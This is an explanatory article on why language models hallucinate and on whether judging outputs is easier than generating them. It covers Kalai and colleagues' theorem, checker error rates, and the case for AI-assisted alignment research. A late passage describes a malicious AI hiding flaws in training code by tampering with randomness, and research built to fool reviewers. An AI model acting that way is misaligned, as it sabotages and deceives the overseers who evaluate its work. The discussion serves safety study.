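# When a model's ability to judge validity limits the reliability of what it generates

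## Valid outputs, error rates and what it means for a model to judge

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and produces text by drawing from those probabilities, usually one word or word fragment at a time. It can also grade text. A user can ask it for the capital of France, or ask it whether "London" is a correct answer to that question. Developers often combine the two abilities. For example, a coding agent writes a patch and then reviews it, or one model filters another's answers before anyone reads them. Researchers disagree about how the two abilities depend on each other. This matters in practice because models still produce hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as plausible but false statements, and a good judge of validity looks like an obvious remedy.

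### One question with 365 possible answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author. They told it to give the day and month, and to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

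If we leave out 29 February, the question has 365 possible dates, one right and 364 wrong. A *valid output* is one that meets the stated standard of correctness, in this case the right date. Every other plausible output is an *error*. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, which makes up the vast majority of possible strings. An *abstention*, such as "I don't know", counts as valid because it makes no claim. The *generation error rate* is the probability that an output sampled from the model is an error.

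Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 30%, "I don't know" 10%, and each of three wrong dates 20%. Its generation error rate is 60%, its accuracy (the share of questions it answers correctly) is 30%, and it abstains the remaining 10% of the time. Because models can abstain, one model can have a lower error rate than another without being more accurate. In the extreme case, a model that always abstains has an error rate of zero but is useless. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors than o4-mini, which answers almost everything and errs on more than three quarters of the questions, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

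An error rate only has meaning relative to a standard of correctness fixed beforehand. That standard is not in dispute for birthdays, but it can be elsewhere. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, and found that the ranking of the tools changes with the definition of fabrication. Citing a real paper under the wrong conference is an error, but publication venues have not agreed on whether it counts as fabrication.

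### Training and calibration

The probabilities in the birthday example come from training, which has two stages. In the first stage, next-word training, the developer adjusts the model to assign high probability to the text in a very large collection. This produces a *base model*. The developer then trains the base model further on instructions, preferences or rewards to produce a *post-trained model*. The assistants that the public uses are post-trained models.

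The two kinds tend to differ in *calibration*, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and the frequencies in the data. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she announces a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she gives. A forecaster who announces the long-run average every morning is also calibrated, though this takes little skill. Similarly, a model with no information about a birthday is calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, yet it outputs a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

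Kalai and colleagues' theorem about judgement and error requires only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold. The texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability should make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. Next-word training tends to bring a model closer to this condition, but post-training can move it further away. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

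### Three things called judging

The literature uses "judging" for three different measurements, and a claim that holds for one of them may fail for another.

The *implied judgement* is a verdict that an observer reads off the model's probabilities without asking the model anything. An output counts as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, and as an error otherwise. As Vempala (2025) describes it in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, one just looks at the probability of a text. He and his co-authors set the threshold at one divided by the number of possible errors, which for the birthday is 1/364, or about 0.27%. In the example above, the right date, "I don't know" and the three favoured wrong dates exceed this threshold and count as valid, while the other 361 wrong dates count as errors.

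A model's *asked verdict* is the answer it gives when shown an output and asked whether it is valid. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) tested this by sending a model's answer back to the same model with a yes-or-no question.

A separate checker can also judge validity. A *checker* is any model or procedure that accepts or rejects outputs. It may be the generating model under a new prompt, a different model, a set of unit tests for a program, or a lookup in a register of publications. A checker can use information that the generator does not have.

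In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) scored the same candidate answers in three ways that roughly match these senses. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model was Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. For the third score, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, on answers to other questions that they had labelled right or wrong.

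| Candidate answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

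The model's probabilities heavily favour BMW, and "Volvo Buses" did not appear once in 1,000 samples. When asked, the model gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same very high score. Only the probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones. But a checker that accepted only answers with a probe score above one half would reject all six, so a good ranking is not enough to make a good accept-or-reject rule.

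### Why the three come apart

Part of the reason is that the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so correct answers have to share probability, while a judge can accept any number of outputs. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of naming a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, but a generator will give the first a higher probability because it is the more common phrase. Similarly, when a generator is asked for an example of a noble gas, helium gets more probability than oganesson. A low probability may therefore mean that a phrase is rare rather than wrong.

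Rodriguez and colleagues measured this effect by checking how often a small Gemma model gave a correct response a higher probability than an incorrect response to the same instruction. It did so 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure rose to 81% after they discounted each response by how probable it was without the instruction. Much of what looked like poor implied judgement was therefore an effect of word frequency. The birthday question avoids this problem because it fixes the format, so each date can be written only one way.

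*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) points out that a question about a sentence tests both whether the model represents some distinction and whether it can report on it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) compared asking with measuring probabilities on 21 open models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, so that one is grammatical and the other is not. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed poorly, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by probability, and larger ones did better when asked. A model's answers also tracked its own probabilities no better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random start, so the answers do not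 seem to be a readout of the model's own probabilities.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give a reason for caution about preferring models whose verdicts agree with their outputs. They had ten frontier models produce outputs with a given property and then judge whether the outputs had it. In a clinical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed mistakes. This is a correlation across ten models in one field, but there is a plausible mechanism, since a model that applies the same wrong rule when generating and when judging will approve its own error.

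### Acceptance rates and the choice of test items

A checker can reject valid outputs or accept invalid ones, so measuring its reliability takes two numbers. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of valid outputs it accepts, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of invalid outputs it accepts. A checker that accepts everything scores 100% on both. Claude Sonnet 4 came fairly close to this in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking difficult mathematics step by step. It labelled the great majority of steps as correct, so its true acceptance rate was high whichever model had written the solution.

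Kim and colleagues' citation tests show that one of these rates can be misleading without the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both accepted about 9% of the faulty references, or slightly less, but Claude accepted 84% of the valid references and DeepSeek only 30%. An editor using DeepSeek would have to clear most of the valid references by hand.

The *misclassification rate* is the share of test items that a judge labels wrongly, counting both kinds of failure. It depends on the mix of valid items and errors in the test. A checker that accepts everything is wrong half the time on an evenly split test, but only 5% of the time if one item in twenty is an error. Kalai and colleagues fix the mix in their *Is-It-Valid problem*, where half of the items come from valid training text and half are errors drawn uniformly at random.

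How well a model appears to judge validity also depends on which errors go into the test. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, note that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". When they asked about the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. Gekhman and colleagues drew their wrong answers from the model's own samples because random names would have been trivial to rule out.

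The birthday example shows how much the false acceptance rate can depend on which wrong dates are tested. The model that gives 20% to each of three wrong dates implicitly judges those three to be valid. When the test draws wrong dates at random from all 364, the false acceptance rate is 0.8%. When it draws them from the model's own output, the rate is 100%, because the model generates only wrong dates that it accepts. The second rate is the relevant one for a person reading the model's answers, who sees only the errors it generates.

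The example is extreme because the model uses the same probabilities to generate and to judge. A separate checker may or may not share the generator's mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a checker that is excellent at catching random errors can still miss many of the errors made by the generator it works with, and concludes that checkers should be tested on that generator's own errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both as generators and as checkers on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems with known answers. As the generators got stronger, checkers caught a substantially smaller share of their errors. In *Hard2Verify*, the three models tested as checkers also found errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4 than in those of the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.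 A false acceptance rate measured on a weak model's mistakes is therefore likely to understate the rate for a strong one.

### Three views of the relation

The *generator-verifier gap* is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them on the same questions. Opinions differ on what the gap implies for reliability. One view is that weak judgement forces errors, because a calibrated model whose probabilities do not separate valid outputs from invalid ones must generate some invalid ones. Another is that judging is usually easier than generating, so a checker, even the same model in that role, can catch and correct many of the errors made in generation. A third is that judging can be the harder task, and that a model may produce good answers which it cannot reliably tell from bad ones.

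## First view: a model that cannot tell valid from invalid must generate errors

The first view starts from the implied judgement, which classifies a statement as valid or invalid using the model's own probabilities. Kalai and colleagues used it in a *reduction*, a proof that a solution to one problem would also solve another. They proved that a calibrated model that seldom generated errors would also classify validity well, so in any area where no classifier does well, every calibrated model will generate errors. They published the argument in September 2025 and revised it for *Nature* in April 2026, keeping the same central inequality.

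### The theorem

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. Training text follows a probability distribution p, which the theorem assumes is free of errors. The model has a distribution p̂. The generation error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ assigns to texts in E.

Because the Is-It-Valid problem is split evenly between training text and random errors, a valid text x turns up in the test with probability p(x)/2, and each error with probability 1/(2|E|). The classifier is the implied judgement with its threshold at 1/|E|: it labels x valid if p̂(x) is greater, and an error otherwise. Since 1/|E| is the chance of hitting a particular error when drawing one at random, the classifier accepts a text if the model would produce it more often than such a draw would. If err_iiv is the share of test items that this classifier labels wrongly,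 then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 makes up for each half of the test having only half the weight. A classifier that does no better than a coin toss has an err_iiv of 1/2, which doubles to an error rate of 1.

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong responses than valid ones. A birthday question has two valid responses (the date and an abstention) and 364 wrong ones, so the term is about 0.55%. For a true-or-false question, the term is at least 1, which makes the inequality useless.

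The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that is above the threshold and the share of training text that is. For example, if 95% of the output but only 80% of the training text is above the threshold, δ is 0.15.

The inequality holds for any p̂ whatsoever. It does not depend on neural networks, or on producing text one word at a time.

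### The proof

The classifier fails when it accepts an error above the threshold or rejects a valid text below it.

Each accepted error has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. Because it lies above the threshold, the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice that weight. The total probability that the model generates an accepted error is therefore at least twice what these errors contribute to err_iiv.

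Let b be the share of training text below the threshold. All of this text is valid, but the classifier rejects it. Because training text makes up half the test, this adds b/2 to err_iiv, and so b to 2·err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model must place at least b − δ of its output below the threshold. Some of that output may be valid, but there are at most |V| valid texts, and each one below the threshold has probability at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, is errors. Adding the results for the two sides of the threshold gives the theorem.

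A calibrated model has to give some probability to texts that are individually improbable, because some of the training text is like that. If errors vastly outnumber valid texts among such texts and the model cannot tell them apart, most of this probability goes to errors.

People usually give a model a prompt, so Kalai and colleagues also proved a version with prompts. Each item is now a prompt c with a response. V_c and E_c are the valid and erroneous responses to that prompt, and the threshold is one divided by the smallest number of errors that any prompt has. The inequality becomes

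err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − (largest |V_c|) / (smallest |E_c|) − δ

and the proof goes through as before. This version assumes that the prompts in the training data follow the same distribution as those that users send. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it fails. A practical restriction follows from the middle term. A single prompt with only one possible wrong answer makes the bound useless for the whole collection, so it is best to apply the theorem to one type of question at a time.

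### Why next-word training makes δ small

Next-word training minimises the *cross-entropy* loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to that text.

Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts in A by a factor s, and then rescale everything so that the total is one again. If the original loss is L, the new loss is

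L − p(A) · log s + log(s · p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. In the example with 95% and 80%, the slope is +0.15, so making s slightly smaller than 1 would lower the loss. If a model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment and its δ is not zero, it has not reached a minimum of the loss. Training therefore tends to reduce δ, though any particular model's δ may not be small. We can easily estimate δ by comparing the fraction of training text samples that exceed the threshold with the fraction of model output samples that do.

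A small δ does not require any knowledge. For example, a model that gives each of the 365 dates the same probability has no date above the threshold, so its δ is zero. But its err_iiv is 1/2, so by the theorem nearly all its output must be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues describe a program that avoids errors altogether by looking up a fixed set of questions in a database, doing sums with a calculator, and otherwise outputting "I don't know". If such a program's probabilities don't separate valid texts from errors, the theorem implies that its δ must be large. For this reason, they hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, a claim examined in a later section.

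### The birthday case worked through

Suppose the training distribution consists entirely of people's birthdays, with no abstentions, and 20% of its probability is on people whose birthdays did not appear in the training sample. The model has memorised all the birthdays that did appear, and for everyone else it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues use a model of this kind in their proofs.

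The model gives each date for an unseen person a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all 365 dates, including the right one. Unseen people account for 20% of the valid test items, and the classifier gets all of these wrong. It makes no mistakes on the wrong dates. Since valid items are half of the test, err_iiv is 10%. The memorised birthdays are above the threshold and make up 80% of both the output and the training distribution, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a lower bound of 20% − 0.55%, or about 19.5%. The actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%, because one guess in 365 is right by luck.

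We can change how the model treats unseen people and keep everything else the same:

| What the model does for unseen people | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all dates | 10% | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Picks one date at random and always gives it | 10% on average | 19.9% | below zero | 19.9% on average |
| Always abstains | 10% | 20% | below zero | 0 |

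All three models have equally poor implied judgement, but the theorem guarantees errors only for the evenly spread one. The model that always gives one date is wrong just as often, but its miscalibration cancels the whole bound. Calibration therefore rules out abstention as a way of avoiding errors when the training text seldom abstains, but it does not cause errors in general. Next-word training works against the other two models because they give zero probability to dates that do occur, which makes their cross-entropy infinite.

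### Facts that appear only once

The birthday calculation starts from the share of probability on unseen facts, which nobody can observe directly. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next sample will be new is the fraction of existing samples that occur exactly once. This works because a sample taken out of the collection is new compared with the rest exactly when it occurred only once, so the share of such samples indicates how often a fresh sample would be new.

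The link to language models is older than the reduction. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered arbitrary facts, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday, and where. No rule allows a model to work out such a fact if it is missing from the training data. They assumed that the training data are true, that false statements of this type far outnumber true ones, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, with a probability of at least 99% over training sets of size n,

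hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300 · (number of facts) / (number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If half of the lunch posts in the training data report something that no other post reports, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes.

Kalai and Vempala measure calibration on facts rather than words, because a model can be calibrated on words and still produce mostly gibberish. They give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it.

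Their model of language had no prompts and no abstentions. The 2025 theorem on arbitrary facts has both. For each prompt, nature picks one correct answer uniformly at random, independently of all other prompts, and the training data contain either that answer or an abstention. A prompt is a *singleton* if it appears with an answer exactly once among the N training examples. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Kalai and colleagues proved that for any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

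err ≥ sr − 2 / (smallest |E_c|) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

They also showed that the bound is nearly the best possible by describing a calibrated model whose error rate exceeds sr by at most 13/√N. This model memorises what it has seen and spreads its guesses evenly over the rest.

The term with N accounts for chance in sampling and shrinks slowly as N grows. It is almost 12 percentage points for a million training examples and about 0.5 for a billion. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate on birthdays would be at least about 18.9%.

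The main step of the proof, given in full in Kalai and colleagues' supplement to the *Nature* article, is to treat the answers to unseen prompts as if they were drawn at random after training. This is allowed because training reveals nothing about those answers. Suppose the classifier accepts m of the 365 dates for some unseen person. The chance that it rejects the right date is 1 − m/365, and the share of wrong dates that it accepts is, on average, m/365. These add up to one, and each has half the weight in the test, so the misclassification rate for unseen people averages 1/2 whichever dates the classifier accepts. This is also why err_iiv is the same in all three rows of the table. Twice err_iiv is then at least about the share of probability on unseen facts, which the Good-Turing method estimates by the singleton rate.

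The singleton rate is a share of training examples rather than of people. Suppose a sample of 10,000 birthday mentions contains Einstein 8,000 times and 2,000 other people once each. The singleton rate is 20%, although 2,000 of the 2,001 people are singletons. The theorem's error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up, so a user who asks only about obscure people should expect a much higher error rate than the theorem's figure for all the questions together.

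### Weak models and hard problems

A model may also fail to tell valid from invalid because it belongs to a class of models that cannot represent the distinction, however much data it gets. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the class can reach, with any threshold. For multiple-choice questions with C options, exactly one of them right and no abstention, Kalai and colleagues proved that

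err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

The result does not involve δ, so it also holds for uncalibrated models, and with as few as two options. The proof picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1, so the chance that the classifier accepts a response equals the probability the model assigns to it. The classifier therefore rejects the right answer as often as the model fails to generate it, and accepts a wrong answer only as often as the model generates that answer. This relates the average misclassification rate to the error rate, and at least one threshold has a misclassification rate no higher than the average.

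Their example uses trigram models. The prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of..." and the same sentence with "He", and the possible completions are "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the previous two words, "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability after both prompts. Judging "her mind" valid or invalid will therefore be right for one prompt and wrong for the other, which makes opt equal to 1/2. With C = 2, the error rate is at least 1/2. It is exactly 1/2, because shifting probability toward either completion lowers the error on one prompt and raises it equally on the other.

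Modern models make similar errors when counting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model processes the word in fragments such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is a better model for this task.

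In other cases the data may determine the answer, but no feasible computation can find it. Suppose each prompt asks for the decryption of a coded message, and the training data always give the correct decryption. If the cipher is secure, no efficient procedure can distinguish a message paired with its own code from a mismatched pair much better than chance. Distinguishing them is the Is-It-Valid problem for these prompts. If every feasible classifier misclassifies at least 49.5% of the time, then by the theorem any feasible model has an error rate of at least 99%, less δ and a negligible term that depends on the number of possible messages. The model can still be calibrated, for instance by spreading its probability evenly over all messages. It can avoid errors by always abstaining, but then its δ is close to 1, because the training data contain no abstentions.

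### Which errors the view predicts

The theorem predicts errors when err_iiv must be large, as with facts that the training data mention at most once, distinctions that a class of models cannot represent, and problems too hard to compute. It does not predict spelling mistakes. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples and apply to new sentences, so "Greatings" is easy to classify as an error and the lower bound is close to zero. The same holds for grammar and for what Kalai and Vempala call systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger.

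Capital cities are arbitrary facts, but they appear often in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get them wrong. Celebrities' birthdays are similar, but other people's birthdays may appear only in a single obituary.

References to publications fit less well. The same title turns up on personal pages, in CVs and in several indexes, so the singleton rate should be low, but invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee few errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which would make this a case of a poor model. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and researchers could blame almost any unexpected error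 on a poor model after the fact. The prediction about one-off facts is easier to test, because researchers can measure the singleton rate before they look at the model's output.

According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns tested Kalai and Vempala's prediction by running simulations that varied how much of the training set was novel, and hallucination changed as predicted.

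### Later refinements

In the table above, a confident guesser errs as often as a calibrated one, so it is unclear how much calibration matters. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination*, replaced calibration with a simpler property. A model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements that are not in its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability it gives to them. They use Kalai and Vempala's setting, which has no prompts and assumes that all training statements are true and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

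Everything in the training data is true, so a model that hallucinates must generate statements that are not in that data. The converse holds with high probability: a model that generates unseen statements also hallucinates. Suppose that at most K statements are true in all and that U statements are unseen. Any particular unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/U, so when K is much smaller than U, an unseen statement to which the model gives some probability is almost certainly false.

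Das and Srivastava also give a lower bound on the hallucination rate. For any failure probability f between K/U and 1, the hallucination rate is at least (1 − K/(f · U)) times the innovation rate, with probability at least 1 − f. With 1,000 true statements (K), a million unseen ones (U) and f = 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 90% of the model's innovation is false.

The bound does not weaken as the training set grows. It does not assume calibration, so it also covers the model that always gives one date for an unseen person. But it does assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is a strong assumption because it excludes learning from patterns. A model that has learned to add, for example, can produce a correct sum that was not in its training data. The result applies to arbitrary facts, where a model can reliably avoid errors only by keeping to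 what it has seen.

The bound is much weaker when one starts from the probability of unseen facts instead of the innovation rate. Das and Srivastava divide that probability by K + 1 to get a bound on the innovation rate. If 20% of the probability is on unseen facts and K is 1,000, calibration guarantees an innovation rate of only about 0.02%. Kalai and Vempala's bound would be close to 20%, but if the training set is large, it needs an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

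Das and Srivastava first repeated the setup of Miao and Kearns, with 10,000 invented records that each contain a name, a date of birth, an employer and four other details. They trained small models that predict each word from the few words before it. Every new record these models produced was false, so the innovation rate equaled the hallucination rate. This is unsurprising, since the records had no pattern to learn.

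Das and Srivastava then trained similar models on 2,350 customer reviews, and had a person and four language models judge whether each output could be a review. Innovation again closely tracked the rate of rejected outputs. However, text that doesn't read like a review is closer to gibberish than to a plausible falsehood, so the experiment offers little evidence about hallucination in the usual sense. They leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

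In the birthday case, the model errs because it never saw the fact. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) instead considers a model that has seen every fact but has too little memory to store them all. The facts are a random selection from a far larger set of plausible statements, and every other statement counts as false. The model gives each statement a confidence score.

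Guo and Li proved that, when the loss is logarithmic as in ordinary training, a model with limited memory does best by giving all facts the same high score, giving a fraction q of false statements that same score, and giving the rest a score of zero. This uses the memory better than forgetting some facts or being unsure about many. With a memory of m bits per fact, q is 1/2^m, so each additional bit halves it. At 10 bits per fact, about one false statement in a thousand gets the same score as the facts. One of their experiments used 10,000 "true" identifiers out of the 10 trillion possible 13-digit numbers. A model with 10 bits per fact would then give about 10 billion false numbers the same score as the true ones.

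No threshold can separate these false statements from the facts, because they have the same score. Guo and Li extended the result to any rule that accepts or rejects statements by comparing a score from the model with a threshold, including the classifier in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. For a given amount of memory, such a rule can accept fewer falsehoods only by rejecting more facts.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on very small models trained on random strings of letters, and on a two-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on random identifiers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. In the small models, some false strings scored as high as the true ones, as predicted. Both kinds of model used 12% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates, which is fairly close to optimal. Commercial models are much larger and have far more memory, but Guo and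 Li argue that grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge compete for that memory and take precedence in training, because they reduce the loss more. This could explain why models invent references to works that their training data mention many times. It also explains why looking facts up in an external database helps, since those facts then take up none of the model's memory.

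## Second view: judging is easier than generating, so checking can correct a generator

The second view holds that much useful work is easier to check than to produce. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. On this view, a person or a model can often reject bad answers without being able to produce good ones, and developers can use those judgements to improve what a model generates. This doesn't apply to most of the first view's examples, which are facts such as birthdays, because a person who doesn't know the date can't judge a proposed one either.

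### Problems that are quick to check and slow to solve

A *Hamiltonian cycle* is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. We can check a proposed trip through 30 points by confirming that it lists each point once and that the network has a link for each of the 30 steps. Finding such a trip can be far harder, because there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips and no known method is fast on every network.

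Computer scientists describe this asymmetry with the classes *P* and *NP*. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a *certificate*, that a computer can check quickly. If the question is whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the cycle itself is a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that a computer can quickly check certificates for some problems that it can't quickly solve.

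Answers to other kinds of question can also come with a certificate. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. A newer example concerns the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which implies that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain test on its derivatives, it never sends two different inputs to the same output. *Verification Is the Real Capability* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Fable helped produce a counterexample that fits in a tweet. Two calculations confirm it by showing that the map passes the test and that two different inputs give the same output.

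The asymmetry covers only "yes" answers: nobody knows of a short certificate for the claim that a network has *no* Hamiltonian cycle. It guarantees that a fast checking procedure exists, but a language model may still carry out that procedure badly. A date of birth given on its own comes with nothing to check it against, though a record such as a birth certificate would be enough to verify it.

### The argument for delegating work to AI

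Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, based a safety strategy on this asymmetry in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He proposed building an AI system that does alignment research (research on how to make AI systems behave as intended) while people evaluate its work. If evaluation is easier than generation, people can supervise research they could not have done themselves. When the work becomes too hard to evaluate unaided, a second AI system can help by pointing out flaws. Evaluating that help should be easier still, so people can repeat the step. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described this idea as the common theme of methods for training AI to help supervise AI. He expects the recursion to work long enough to automate much of alignment research, but not indefinitely.

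Apart from NP, Leike's evidence comes mostly from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. His most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and reviewing it takes about 12. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

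That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, roughly the conference's usual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since both committees may favor the same flawed work. Still, the example shows that 12 hours of reviewing give some information about the quality of 1,000 hours of work.

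Leike gives exceptions too. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that some data is an encrypted picture of a dog. When he used the signature example in another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a listener pointed out that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them. Whether judging is easier can therefore depend on how people set up the task.

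Leike argues that if evaluating alignment research were no easier than generating it, human researchers would be in trouble too, because whoever found a solution could not convince anyone else. This is a good reason to hope that evaluation is easier, but it is not evidence that it is. Joe Carlsmith refines the claim in *video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, observing that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

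Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defends the principle for cryptography, where experts have often overlooked flaws. He thinks it is clearly easier to recognise a good cryptosystem than to design one, and easier to recognise an attack than to devise one, even though people make mistakes at both. He has also described a way to give the checker as much information as the generator. A planning system and its supervisor would be two outputs of the same model and would receive the same data. The planner would be trained on how people rate the consequences of its plans, and the supervisor on how they rate the accuracy of its answers.

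Leike's main caveat concerns outputs designed to mislead. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in training code by manipulating the source of randomness, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. If the code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. John Wentworth goes further in a comment on *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, objecting that selecting for research that looks good also selects for research that fools the reviewer. Christiano replied that it is unclear how big this problem is.

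OpenAI tested part of the plan while Leike worked there. His team trained a model to find bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code, then asked people to judge whether programs were correct without running them. Those who had the model's critiques did slightly better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The test therefore neither supports nor refutes the plan, and Leike expected a clearer result with a stronger critic.

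### Verifiability and training

Leike's argument is about supervision, while Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes a related claim about capability. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicted that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The reason is that reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a checker supplies one. According to Wei, training works best when people agree on what counts as a good solution and a checker can score many attempts within seconds, with little noise and finely enough to rank them.

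His example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the better ones. One of its problems was finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. Such a system can start without a method for finding the answer, because measuring each proposed hexagon shows which proposals to keep.

Wei also notes that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work beforehand. An answer key makes any competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does much the same for a program. In both cases someone has already done the hard part, so checking is easier than generating during the training run, but not over the whole project, which includes that earlier work. Some tasks are hard to make verifiable this way. For example, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

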